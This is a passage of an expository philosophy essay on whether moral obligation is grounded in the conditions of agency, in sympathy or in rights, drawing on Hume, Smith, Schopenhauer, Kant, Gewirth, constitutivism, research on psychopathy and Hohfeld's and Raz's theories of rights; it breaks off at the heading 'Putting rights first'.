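# Moral Obligation Grounded in the Conditions of Agency

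## What it means to ground an obligation, and the three proposed grounds

An obligation is something a person must do, or must not do, rather than something it would merely be kind or clever to do. To ground an obligation is to say what makes it hold. One family of theories grounds obligation in agency, the capacity to act for purposes. On these theories, an agent must not harm others because of what being an agent involves or requires. Immanuel Kant gave this view its classic form in the eighteenth century, and Alan Gewirth, Onora O'Neill, Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith have since defended versions of it. Of its two main rivals, one grounds obligation in sympathy and the other in rights.

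Suppose an agent can profit by permanently destroying another mind's ability to form and pursue purposes. The act is secret, so nobody will punish the agent or think worse of it, and the agent will feel neither pity nor regret. Most people would say that the agent must not do this. What, if anything, forbids it, given that neither self-interest nor sympathy gives the agent a reason to refrain?

### Four questions in one

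The question "Why must the agent not do it?" can be about what makes the obligation hold, what would move someone to keep it, how anyone knows of it, or whom the agent owes it to. A cashier who refrains from stealing only for fear of prison keeps an obligation, but that fear is not why the obligation exists. Korsgaard insists on this distinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports her argument, someone who asks how the wrongness of deception binds us is asking about the prohibition's authority, not just about human psychology.

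Knowing of an obligation is different again. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argues in *Moral Distinctions Not Derived from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that an act cannot become wrong because reason discovers its wrongness, since the wrongness must already be there for reason to find. (Kantians who think that practical reasoning produces moral truths, and does not detect them, would resist this.)

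The questions are distinct, but an answer to one can count against an answer to another. Hume's best-known argument against founding morality on reason uses a claim about motive to reach a conclusion about ground. He argues that morality influences what people do and reason alone never does, so morality cannot come from reason. Anyone who grounds obligation in reason or agency has to reject part of this argument, by holding either that reason alone can move people or that an obligation can bind someone it doesn't motivate. It is hard to avoid choosing between these replies when considering an unfeeling agent.

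### Agents, patients and duties

An agent is a being that acts for purposes it has chosen or can reflect on. Unlike a thermostat, a woman who books a train to see her sister is an agent, since she could ask herself whether the visit is a good idea. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it has duties of its own. A newborn baby is the usual example.

An obligation is categorical if it binds an agent whatever the agent wants. "You should leave by eight" is not categorical when its only point is to catch a train, because it no longer applies if you give up the trip. "You must not poison the well" applies whatever you want. To bind an agent, an obligation must apply to them and give them a reason to comply. *Constitutive Arguments* (Tubert 2010) takes from Philippa Foot the example of etiquette, whose rules apply even to people who don't care about them. We can judge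 anyone by such a rule, but it does not follow that everyone has a reason to obey it.

A directed duty is one that an agent owes to someone in particular, whom the agent wrongs by breaking it. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, gives the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. Someone who breaks the promise does wrong and also wrongs Stephanie. A stranger who burns her house down wrongs her too, so a directed duty can exist without prior dealings between the parties. In a more minor example from De Kenessey (2019), someone who stamps on a carefully built sand castle for fun wrongs its builder. By contrast, if there is a duty not to fell redwoods for fun, Jonker thinks we can understand it as owed to nobody and based on the value of the trees.

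Philosophers disagree about what gives a duty its direction. May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, discusses theories based on control, demand and interest. Jonker proposes that the person to whom we owe a duty is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. The secret damage is a difficult case for any theory of this kind because it may destroy the abilities a victim would use to complain or forgive. Jonker observes that third parties may insist on a duty when the victim is too timid or unaware to do so. The victim's silence is therefore not evidence that the agent owed it nothing.

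### Sympathy, rights, agency

"Sympathy" can mean feeling what another feels or feeling concern for another, and either might serve as a ground. Hume's version is broader and appeals to disapproval, which is different from sympathy. He writes that if you examine a wilful murder, you will find passions, motives and thoughts, but no vice until you look within yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. Philosophers use "sentimentalism" for views on which moral judgements or obligations depend on feelings of either sort. The agent in our case has no such feeling, so a sentimentalist who still wants to condemn the act must look to someone else's feelings, perhaps those of an informed onlooker.

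The second proposal is that the other mind has a right not to suffer this damage, and that the agent's obligation is the duty corresponding to that right. In *Rights and Demands*, a reply to Frances Kamm, Margaret Gilbert quotes Kamm's understanding that if you have a right, someone else has a duty owed to you in particular as the right-holder. Gilbert replies that much depends on what one means by a directed duty. On this proposal, the obligation doesn't depend on what the agent feels, and it is clear whom the agent would wrong by violating it. But even if a right and a duty always occur together, the right might not explain the duty, because both could depend on something else. Grounding the obligation in a right requires the stronger claim that the duty exists because of the right.

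Those who appeal to the conditions of agency start from the one thing the agent in the case cannot easily deny, that it acts. They argue that in acting it has already accepted some standard, or already stands in some relation, that rules out the damage. They assume neither a feeling nor a prior right. Some of them do affirm rights, including Gewirth, who reaches them as a conclusion.

### Three senses of "conditions of agency"

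The conditions of agency are what a being must have, do or accept to act for purposes at all, or to act with general success. This definition is broad, and philosophers have drawn at least three different starting points from it.

One proposed ground is what an agent must accept in order to act. Korsgaard argues that when we deliberate we confer value on our ends, and so attribute value to ourselves as the ones who set them. On her account, valuing anything requires valuing humanity, by which she means the capacity for rationality. On this view, an agent who thinks the profit worth having is already committed to the value of its own rational nature. Korsgaard uses "agent" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean a being that can step back from its desires and question them. Kant also belongs in this group, since he demands that we act only on principles that could hold as universal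 law. Smith takes a related approach, deriving principles of benevolence and non-interference from the psychology of an ideal agent.

Another starting point is what the other agent needs in order to act. Gewirth gives the fullest list: life, health, food and shelter, freedom of action, enough mental balance to turn wishes into behaviour, and accurate information. An agent who lacks these will act badly or not at all, whatever its purposes. He groups them as freedom and well-being, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* describes as generically necessary to successful agency. The secret damage harms exactly these things, but Gewirth reaches the victim's needs indirectly. As Donald Regan points out, he begins with an agent who has some particular purpose and asks what every such agent is committed to, whatever the purpose. The agent's own needs enter the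 argument at this stage, and the needs of others follow by universalisation, which extends a claim about one agent to every agent in the same position.

The remaining sense concerns what must hold between two agents if they are to deal with each other as agents. J. G. Fichte, Jürgen Habermas and Stephen Darwall start from these conditions, as do philosophers influenced by Hegel who think that rational agency requires recognition by other people. Darwall ties directed duties to what he calls second-personal authority, the authority to make claims on others and hold them responsible. O'Neill's position falls between this group's and Kant's. She holds that reasoning must follow patterns that others could discern, which is a demand on the individual reasoner that already refers to other people.

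Each of these senses leaves something different to prove, so an argument that shifts between them can look much stronger than it is. An agent can admit that another mind needs its faculties without conceding that it owes that mind anything. The agent can less easily dismiss what it must itself accept, but so far this concerns only the agent. Relations between agents involve both parties from the start, but an agent that works in secret has deliberately avoided any dealings with its victim.

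### The chess analogy

Constitutivism is the view that norms for action get their content and authority from what it is to be an agent or to act. Its defenders usually explain it through games. In the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), Luca Ferrero contrasts a player who blunders into checkmate but is still playing chess with someone who moves a rook diagonally and so is not. A chess player needs no separate reason to move the rook in straight lines, because the nature of the game already provides one. If moral norms stood to agency as the rules stand to chess, an agent could not give them up and remain an agent.

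This picture contains two models. *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)* (Hanson, 2025) separates norms that you must follow to count as playing at all from norms that you must follow to play well. Hanson argues that both are constitutive, since part of what it is to play chess is that both apply to you. Morality needs something like the second model. If breaking a moral norm meant ceasing to act, the agent who damages the other mind would have performed no action and could not be blamed for one. Tubert's football version allows for violations. A player who deliberately handles the ball breaks a rule but is still playing, whereas someone who throws the ball about and gives the rule no weight is playing something else.

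Ferrero notes that if constitutivists leave room for wrongdoing by counting even a thoroughly defective action as an action, they can no longer warn wrongdoers that they will stop being agents. That threat was a large part of what made the analogy attractive.

Constitutivists must then derive the content of moral norms from a description of agency. This takes argument because, while the rulebook of chess states its rules, no ordinary description of an agent includes "does not damage other minds". Ferrero describes a difficulty here. A thin idea of agency, such as the bare capacity to act for reasons, is hard to opt out of but may yield very few norms, while a richer idea yields more but invites the question of why one should be that kind of agent.

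Constitutivists must also explain why the norms have authority. Hanson imagines a chess player who ought to move her queen to e5, but takes a phone call and never returns. She has done nothing wrong by the standards of chess, because the norm applied only while she was playing that game. Hanson calls this jurisdictional escapability and distinguishes it from the way we escape etiquette, whose rules still apply to us when we reply that they don't matter. Hanson considers jurisdictional escapability a hallmark of constitutive norms, and concludes that constitutivism suits the norms of belief better than those of morality, which nobody can escape by walking away. Korsgaard answers that agency, unlike chess, is unavoidable, so its norms bind us unconditionally. David Enoch has countered with the shmagent, an imagined being much like an agent that neither has nor cares about the aims that define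 agency.

### From "is" to "ought"

Hume closes the same section of the *Treatise* by complaining that writers on morality start with statements about what is and is not the case, then switch without notice to statements about what ought and ought not to be. He says that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers should explain how it could follow from statements that do not contain it.

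As a thesis about logic, the claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" is harder to state than it looks. Pigden (2025), in his review of *Barriers to Entailment*, sets out an argument Arthur Prior gave in 1960. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows logically that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If that either-or sentence is a moral claim, we have derived an "ought" from an "is". If it is not, we can add the non-moral premise that tea-drinking is not common in England, and the two premises together entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is a moral claim.

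Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), the book under review, proves a repaired version of the is-ought barrier. In standard logics of obligation, something ought to be so if it is so in every ideal world. If the facts stay fixed but different worlds count as ideal, descriptive sentences keep their truth value and normative ones can lose it, so descriptive premises cannot guarantee a normative conclusion. Prior's either-or sentence can follow from descriptive premises without breaking the barrier, because once tea-drinking is common, the sentence is true whichever worlds are ideal. Pigden, who published an earlier proof of his own, draws two conclusions. The barrier does not show that moral claims lack truth, since similar barriers separate claims about particular things from claims about all things, and claims about the past from claims about the future, yet nobody infers that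 claims about the future lack truth. It also does not show that moral facts cannot depend on other facts, since a dependence may be necessary without being a matter of logic.

This is less damaging to arguments from agency than people often suppose, but it does show that no description of what minds are like and what they need, however complete, logically entails that an agent must leave a particular mind alone. A defender of these arguments can reply that calling something an agent already applies norms to it, as calling someone a chess player does, but must then show that moral norms are among them. Or the defender can claim that agency grounds obligation without entailing it, but must then still give the explanation Hume asked for. *The 'is-ought' problem resolved* (Gewirth, 1974) addresses the problem by arguing from inside the agent's point of view, where judgements about what is good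 and what others ought to do are present from the start. Gewirth begins with an "ought" that the agent addresses to others on its own behalf, and he still has to turn it into one that the agent must obey for the sake of somebody else.

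## Sympathy as the ground, and the evidence that moral judgement needs it

Gewirth has to explain how a claim that an agent makes on its own behalf becomes a duty towards somebody else. Sympathy seems to make this explanation unnecessary, because if your injury pains me, I already have a motive to prevent it. This motive gives sentimentalism much of its appeal, but it is missing in the case of the secret damage, where the agent who profits by destroying another mind's purposes feels nothing for that mind. Hume, Adam Smith and Arthur Schopenhauer can all condemn such an agent, but they have much more trouble giving it a reason to stop.

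### Hume's case against reason

Hume was arguing against philosophers who thought that reason could discover right and wrong much as it discovers truths of geometry. He argued that morality moves people, that reason alone does not, and that nothing active can rest on something inactive, so morality cannot rest on reason alone. He thought this inference was beyond dispute, and that an opponent could avoid the conclusion only by denying that reason is inactive.

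Hume defends that premise by arguing that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. The belief that a bridge is safe represents the bridge, correctly or not, but the desire to cross it represents nothing, so it cannot be false and reason cannot correct it. Reason affects conduct only indirectly, by telling us that something we would want or fear exists, or by finding the means to what we already want. We can make mistakes about both. In Hume's example, a man sees a fruit from a distance, mistakenly thinks it delicious, and then chooses a bad way of reaching it. We feel sorry for him, but nobody thinks him wicked for these two errors. If such errors were the source of immorality, an error about an apple would be as immoral as one about a kingdom.

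Hume also denies that reason detects wrongness in the relations between things. He argues that a sapling which overtops and kills its parent oak stands in the same relation to it as a child who murders a parent, yet nobody blames the tree. To the objection that the sapling chose nothing, he replies that choice is only a different cause of the same relation. That seems too quick, since a rationalist could say that the relation between a choice and its victim is the one that matters. Hume gives a better example later, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Ingratitude sets ill will against kindness, but someone who returns kindness for ill will creates the same contrast, and we praise them.

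Reason keeps a large role on this view, because we can learn what an act will do only by reasoning. The agent in our case may know in exact detail what it is about to destroy, but Hume thinks this knowledge won't move it if it is indifferent to the outcome. Even if a rationalist found a moral relation that every mind could perceive, a mind could still know what virtue requires without willing it. The rationalist must therefore also show that the relation would govern every well-disposed mind, however different those minds were otherwise. Philosophers who ground obligation in agency try to show this by starting from the will.

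The premise about morality is the weaker one. "Moral convictions influence action" could mean that they always do, or that they usually do in people with ordinary desires. If they only usually do, a rationalist can say that reason produces the conviction and some desire, such as the wish to do right, provides the motivation. Hume's argument depends on the claim that they always do, and an unfeeling person who sincerely judged an act wrong but was not at all deterred would be a counterexample.

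### Catching a feeling and correcting for distance

Hume explains how sympathy works in *Of the love of fame*, a section of the *Treatise* about pride. You see a man's face, hear his voice and infer that he is grieving. You then have only an idea of grief, which you attribute to him as you would any other fact. In Hume's theory, an idea differs from the experience it copies only in force and liveliness, so whatever makes the idea lively enough turns it into grief of your own. The extra liveliness comes from your awareness of yourself, which is always vivid and enlivens anything your mind connects with you. Sympathy works even between strangers because all human beings resemble one another. A common language or country, family ties and physical nearness all strengthen it.

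Sympathy here means feeling what another feels, and concern for the other follows from it. Hume later compares human minds to strings wound to the same tension, where the movement of one passes to the rest. He says that even before a surgical operation began, seeing the bandages laid out and the irons heated would fill him with pity and terror.

The relations that make sympathy possible also make it partial. Hume raises this as an objection to his own theory. We sympathise more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we think equally well of the same character in China and in England, so our esteem apparently doesn't come from sympathy. He answers that we learn to judge people from a general point of view. We set aside our own position and interests and sympathise with those who deal with the person we are judging. A diligent servant may inspire warmer feelings than Marcus Brutus, the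 Roman who helped to kill Caesar, but we don't call the servant the better man, because we know that Brutus would move us more if we were as close to him. We make a similar allowance for distance when we judge the beauty of a face twenty paces away. Without these corrections, Hume argues, people could hardly talk about character with each other.

Hume admits that our feelings often don't adjust to the general point of view, and that we then correct our language but not our feelings. He also allows that sympathy can make us disapprove without making us act. A visitor may dislike a badly planned house on its owner's behalf and still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. These observations are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with his argument that morality must come from feeling because it moves us, since they imply that someone can judge correctly from the general point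 of view without being moved to act.

Hume can still condemn the secret damage, because anyone who takes up the general point of view will consider the victim and disapprove on its behalf. Secrecy doesn't excuse the agent, since Hume thinks we judge a character by the effects it tends to have, even when circumstances hide or prevent them. The agent's indifference doesn't change the judgement either. Hume observes that Nero soon stopped feeling the horror of murdering his mother, and that our detestation of him expresses our own sentiments and doesn't depend on his.

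### Adam Smith and the victim who cannot complain

Adam Smith, a friend of Hume's, explains sympathy differently from him in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith holds that we sympathise mainly by imagining ourselves in another person's situation, so we can feel on their behalf what they do not feel themselves. He describes a man who has lost his reason and laughs and sings, unaware that anything is wrong. We pity him because we imagine being in his condition while keeping the judgement to understand it. This case is harder for Hume to explain because the man has no grief for others to catch, so Hume appeals to general rules about which misfortunes usually bring grief. The mind in our case could be in the same state as this man, because damage that destroys the ability to form purposes may leave its victim content.

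Smith can also explain how such a victim is wronged. On his view, an act deserves punishment when an impartial spectator, someone who knows the facts and has no stake in them, would share the sufferer's resentment. If the sufferer is dead, we imagine the resentment for them. Because the spectator takes the sufferer's side in particular, the duty is owed to the sufferer even when they can no longer complain.

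Smith also means the impartial spectator to govern our own conduct, and he concedes that when we are tempted to harm others, conscience restrains us rather than sympathy for them. He imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on the uncertainty of life and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save the finger. Smith says that benevolence is far too weak to explain this, and attributes the man's restraint to conscience, which he also calls reason and principle. Smith remains a sentimentalist because he thinks that conscience develops out of feeling, as we learn to see ourselves through other people's eyes and want to deserve their approval. An agent that never cared what anyone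 thought of it might therefore never have developed a conscience.

### Schopenhauer on compassion

Schopenhauer makes the boldest claim for sympathy, arguing in *On the Basis of Morality* (1840) that only compassion gives an act moral worth. He reasons that every deliberate act aims at somebody's good or harm. If I am after my own good, the act is egoistic and has no moral worth. My act can have moral worth only if another's suffering moves me as directly as my own would, and this is compassion. Its weaker form keeps us from injuring people, and its stronger form makes us help them.

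Schopenhauer illustrates this with two young men, Caius and Titus, who each plan to murder a rival in love but decide against it. Caius explains that he could not will his principle as a law for everyone, or gives a reason from any other moral theory the reader prefers. Titus says that when he began the preparations, he saw what was about to happen to his rival and felt sorry for him. Schopenhauer asks which of them is better, and expects readers to choose Titus.

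Schopenhauer's argument by elimination is not fully convincing. Someone may keep a promise to a dead friend simply because she made it, and he would have to treat her motive as disguised egoism or disguised compassion. More importantly, his theory is about moral worth, and he dismisses categorical obligation. He regards Kant's unconditional "ought" as a remnant of theology, since he thinks a command makes sense only with a threat or promise behind it. He can tell the unfeeling agent that it has a bad character and is doing wrong, because by "wrong" he means injuring another. But he believes that character is inborn and that no preaching will change it, so he would not expect the agent to see either claim as a reason to stop.

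### Kant's philanthropist and a child on a waiting list

Kant had already described someone whom Schopenhauer's theory seems to get wrong. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a man who has always enjoyed helping people loses his feeling for them through grief. He can still help, and he overcomes his indifference and does so because it is his duty. Kant says that the man's help now has true moral worth for the first time.

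Kant thinks sympathy deserves praise and encouragement, but on Barbara Herman's influential reading, he objects that it produces right action only by luck. In a 1981 article, she imagines a kind person who sees a man struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum and helps him, without realizing that he is a thief.

Sentimentalists can explain how the grieving philanthropist can act from duty. Hume notes in the *Treatise* that a person who finds he lacks some common good motive may hate himself for it, and may do the act it would have prompted from a sense of duty. Schopenhauer says that compassionate people adopt principles for the times when compassion fails them, and compares these principles to a reservoir. On both accounts, the duty gets its content from what people generally feel.

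A Kantian will object that if duties get their content from human feelings, different feelings would have given us different duties, and the secret damage would have been acceptable in a world where every onlooker cheered it. Kant looks for principles that all agents could adopt, whatever they feel. Simon Blackburn offers sentimentalists their best answer in *Spreading the Word* (1984). When we ask whether cruelty would be fine if people approved of it, we are asking a moral question, and we have to answer it with the feelings we actually have. Given those feelings, we condemn cruelty for what it does to the victim, who would suffer just as much in front of a cheering crowd. So sentimentalists can say that the act is wrong because of the damage, and use sentiment to explain what we are doing when we call it wrong. This position is more defensible, but it no longer makes sympathy the ground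 of the obligation in any simple sense.

Strong sympathy can also lead people to act unfairly. Daniel Batson and colleagues showed this in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995). In one of their two experiments, 60 students heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was waiting for help from a charity. The researchers asked half of them to imagine how Sheri felt and the other half to listen objectively. The students could then move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with greater need or a longer wait. About three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings did so, compared with a third of the rest. In the other experiment, participants who had been led to feel for someone and then favoured that person agreed that this was less fair and less moral than impartial treatment.

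Batson's findings fit the accounts of Hume and Smith, who both distinguish the raw feeling from the corrected judgement. His participants seem to have had both at once. It is harder to explain why anyone should accept the correction. Hume says we need a common standpoint to talk and live together, which is a good reason for most people but a poor one for an agent whose plan depends on nobody ever discussing what it did.

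### Psychopathy, autism and the making of moral judgements

If moral judgement depends on sympathy, people with very little sympathy should be bad at it. Philosophers have therefore given a lot of attention to psychopathy, a personality disorder that clinicians associate with callousness and antisocial behaviour. Researchers in prisons and secure hospitals usually measure it with the revised Psychopathy Checklist. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster*, each item is scored from 0 to 2, and the usual threshold for psychopathy is 25 or 30 out of 40.

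There is decent evidence for the supposed lack of feeling in psychopathy. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies of 5,328 people that measured narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. It distinguished affective empathy, which is feeling with others, from cognitive empathy, which is knowing what others feel. Psychopathy had the strongest negative correlation with affective empathy, stronger than Machiavellianism (−0.29) and narcissism (−0.13). With a correlation of this sort, many people with psychopathic traits may still feel something.

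The classic evidence about judgement is James Blair's 1995 study, which used a task psychologists had designed for children. Neil Levy explains it in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014). Children as young as three accept that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but they deny that a teacher's permission makes hitting acceptable. Many researchers take this independence from authority as the mark of a moral rule, as opposed to a conventional one. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes Blair's participants as psychiatric hospital patients in the legal category of Psychopathic Disorder. He compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients, and the psychopaths did not reliably draw the distinction. A popular explanation is that psychopaths do not feel for victims, and so cannot see suffering as a reason that holds whatever the authorities say.

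But the psychopaths erred by treating talking in class like hitting, and tended to say that no permission could make either acceptable. This was unexpected, because someone who saw nothing special about hitting ought to accept it, like talking in class, once the teacher agrees. Blair suspected that they wanted to appear reformed, which is plausible for people whose release may depend on it.

*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) used a version of the task designed to avoid this problem. The researchers tested 109 incarcerated offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, and a comparison group from outside prison. They told participants that half of the acts were wrong even without a rule against them and made them choose which ones, so participants could not call every act immoral. Total psychopathy score did not predict how well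 the offenders did, although some components of psychopathy did, as did variables such as intelligence. This result should carry more weight than Blair's, because the study had over five times as many offenders as Blair had patients and its task is harder to game.

Other research suggests that psychopathy is linked to small differences in moral judgement and perhaps larger ones in what people are prepared to do. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies of 4,376 people and found a small but statistically significant link between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) reports on 102 students who were asked, for each of ten moral dilemmas, whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic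 traits were more likely to say that they would harm someone for a greater benefit, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Students answering a questionnaire are very different from violent offenders. Among offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both* reports no meaningful link between total checklist scores and moral decisions, though separate components of psychopathy were related to those decisions in different ways.

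A person can also know a society's rules without accepting them. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which some American online workers were asked whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from other people both in their understanding of social norms and in their own standards. So the view that they know right from wrong as well as anybody and just don't care may also need qualification.

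In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argues that empathy is not essential to moral agency, which requires, as Kant thought, a concern to act on reasons. Her argument is philosophical and draws on published case descriptions and autobiographical accounts, without new data. She notes that some autistic people have great difficulty working out what others feel but are highly conscientious. They want to do the right thing and reason their way to it, often through explicit rules. Psychopaths, by contrast, may read other people well and exploit them.

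The people Kennett describes mainly have difficulty understanding what others feel, which is only one sense of lacking empathy. Someone who misses the signs of distress may care a great deal once they know about it. Victoria McGeer objected in 2008 that the autistic people in such accounts have strong feelings, including a passion for order and consistency, and that these may sustain their moral commitment. If she is right, the cases count against a theory like Hume's, in which moral concern spreads by emotional contagion, but not against the broader idea that morality needs some kind of feeling.

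### Why the studies leave the ground open

Even if further research vindicated Aharoni and colleagues, and psychopaths could sort moral from conventional rules perfectly, Hume could still say that they had learned to use moral language from people who feel. He already allows the rest of us to correct our words when our feelings lag behind. Similarly, a colour-blind child can learn that ripe tomatoes are red, but this doesn't show whether a community where nobody saw colours would have colour words. A whole community without sympathy that developed its own morality would count against Hume, but nobody has one to study.

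If psychopaths failed the task completely, that would be good evidence that human beings need sympathy to learn moral distinctions, but it would not show that obligations exist because of sympathy. Similarly, certain brain injuries leave people unable to do arithmetic, but this does not show that seven and five make twelve because of the injured region. A Kantian could even welcome the failure as a sign that psychopaths reason badly about what others could accept.

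The studies do bear on motive. Hume's argument against reason needs the strong premise that moral judgement always moves those who make it. That premise is false if people can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. The student study suggests that they can, though telling a researcher that an act is unacceptable is not the same as sincerely believing it. The findings also give sentimentalists some practical support, since they make it plausible that a society without sympathy would be dangerous. But the agent in our case could accept all of this research and still ask what it has to do with what the agent must or must not do.

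### The sensible knave

Hume describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that society needs rules of property and that honesty is generally the best policy, but cheats whenever he can do so safely. Hume admits that if the knave thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that satisfies him. A man who feels no revulsion at such a plan, Hume says, has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and we should expect him to behave accordingly.

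Hume then lists what the knave is missing. Honest people have peace of mind and can look back on their conduct with satisfaction, while knaves tend to give in to one temptation too many and get caught. Even a knave who never gets caught has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". An honest person will recognise these reasons, but they will not move the agent who damages another mind. Its secret is safe, it will never regret what it did, and it loses nothing by giving up integrity it would not have enjoyed.

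This case is in one respect easier for Hume than the knave's. A single act of cheating may hurt nobody much, so to condemn it he has to appeal to our sympathy with everyone who benefits from the general rules. Here the damaged mind is a definite victim, and we condemn the act at once out of sympathy with it. This helps to explain our verdict but still gives the agent no reason to act on.

Showing that an agent has a reason to act morally is different from persuading it to do so. A sentimentalist can fairly say that moral theories do not owe wrongdoers an argument that will change their behaviour, since someone who cares only about profit might ignore a perfect proof as easily as a plea for pity. But the question of whether the agent has a reason remains. Foot used etiquette as an example of rules that apply to people without necessarily giving them reasons to comply. Hume's general point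 of view appears to leave morality in the same position, with all of us judging the agent by a standard it has no reason to care about.

### Vogelmann's predator

Vogelmann (2026), in *Sentimentalist Normative Constructivism*, tries to find a reason for such an agent without giving up on sentiment. Constructivists, in his sense, think that a claim about what someone ought to do is true because it follows from that person's own practical outlook, once the outlook is consistent. Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard hold that moral demands follow from any rational outlook, while Humeans such as Sharon Street hold that what a person ought to do depends entirely on what they happen to value. Vogelmann restricts his claim to agents who judge others as virtuous or vicious, and whose judgements reflect their emotional responses to those people.

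Vogelmann considers a predator that values only its own interests. When it can profit by harming someone, it concludes that it has a decisive reason to do so. Vogelmann thinks this commits the predator to holding that a perfectly virtuous agent would do the same, because such an agent has no flaw that would stop it from acting on a decisive reason. Yet when someone preys on the predator, it regards that person as vicious. It is therefore committed to saying both that virtuous agents are predatory and that predatory agents are vicious. If it continues to value its own interests, it can escape the contradiction only by treating the interests of others as at least a limit on what it does. Vogelmann calls this demand weak reciprocity.

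Vogelmann uses sentimentalism to explain why the predator cannot simply approve of those who prey on it. On this view, a trait is a virtue if approval is a fitting response to it. Approving of someone means seeing them as a person to cooperate with, praise or repay, and disapproving means seeing them as someone to shun or punish. Creatures that depend on one another need these responses to choose their partners. Approving of someone who is harming you would make no sense, because they are not a suitable partner for you.

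Vogelmann's argument improves on Hume's reply to the knave because it does not rely on pity or the pleasures of a clear conscience. It requires only that an agent resent being cheated, which an agent may do even if it feels nothing for its own victim. Secrecy does not defeat the argument, since a hidden predator is still an unsuitable partner.

The predator can still reply that other predators are bad partners for it, that it is a bad partner for its victims, and that there is no contradiction in this. Vogelmann answers that "virtue" gets its meaning from a shared practice of choosing partners, so nobody can have a private ideal of virtue. The predator might grant this, admit that it is not virtuous, and deny that a virtuous agent would do everything there is decisive reason to do. The whole argument depends on this link between reasons and virtue, which Vogelmann acknowledges has met severe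 criticism and defends more fully in other work.

He also leaves open whether a group could consistently apply one ideal of virtue to its members and another to outsiders. If it could, weak reciprocity would hold only within the group and would not protect a victim from outside. And he accepts that his conclusion does not apply to every rational being. An agent that never approved or disapproved of anyone would have no conception of virtue for its conduct to contradict.

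## Rights as the ground

Unlike Vogelmann, rights theorists don't need the agent to approve or disapprove of anyone, because they start with the victim. They still have to explain why the victim has a right and how that right can produce a duty.

### Claims and duties

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) showed that people use the word "right" for several different relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* illustrates them with everyday examples. Your right to pick up a shell on the beach is a privilege, which means only that you have no duty to leave the shell where it is. An employee's right to her wages is a claim, which she has if and only if her employer has a duty to her to pay them. Hohfeld also described powers, which are abilities to change someone's rights and duties. You use a power when you invite a neighbour in and so release him from his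 duty to keep out. People have immunities, the last of these relations, when others lack such a power over them.

The right in our case has to be a claim. If the other mind had only a privilege to form purposes, it would do nothing wrong by forming them, but the agent might be equally free to stop it. The claim needs no prior agreement and gives everyone else a duty to respect it, like a child's claim against abuse in the encyclopedia's example.

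Hohfeld's pairing leaves open whether the right grounds the duty, because "if and only if" works in both directions. In *The Nature of Rights*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1988) illustrates the difference between what follows from a fact and what justifies it. Suppose a woman owns a whole street because she bought its houses one by one. Her owning the street implies that she owns the corner house, but the separate purchases justify her title to the street. If she had inherited the street as a whole, her right to the corner house would depend on her right to the street. She owns the same property in both cases, but the order of justification is reversed.

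### Interests and choices

Raz defines rights as the grounds of duties. A being has a right if it can have rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of its well-being is a sufficient reason for holding that someone else has a duty. Apart from artificial persons such as companies, only beings whose well-being has ultimate value can have rights.

Many interests fail this test. In an essay for R. G. Frey's collection *Utility and Rights* (1984), Raz observes that everyone has an interest in living in a beautiful town and a tolerant society, but that one resident's interest is not normally enough to oblige others to create them. The interest in keeping one's ability to form purposes is a much better candidate, because a mind that loses this ability can no longer pursue any of its other interests for itself, and because others can respect the interest just by leaving the mind alone.

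On the rival view, the will theory, a right protects choice by giving its holder control over someone else's duty. If you have promised to drive me to the airport, I can hold you to the promise or let you off. H. L. A. Hart described a right-holder as "a small scale sovereign". Nino writes in *Rights* (1992) that jurists have been divided over whether rights protect interests or choices since the contrast between the nineteenth-century German legal scholars Rudolf von Ihering and Friedrich Carl von Savigny.

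The will theory suits promises and property but has trouble with the secret damage. Before the damage, the mind can refuse or consent, so the agent violates its right. Afterwards the victim can no longer control anyone's duty, including any duty the agent now has to make amends, so a will theorist must find a guardian to exercise that control. Newborn babies raise the same problem, since they have never been able to release anyone from a duty. The interest theory handles both cases more easily, although it has its own problems. Raz thinks that a journalist's right to protect her sources owes much of its importance to the public's interest in news. Frances Kamm objects that if the public's interest justifies the protection, then the journalist's own interest is not sufficient for the duty, and Raz's definition requires that it be sufficient. This objection doesn't affect our case, because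 the victim's interest is sufficient without the public's.

### Putting rights first

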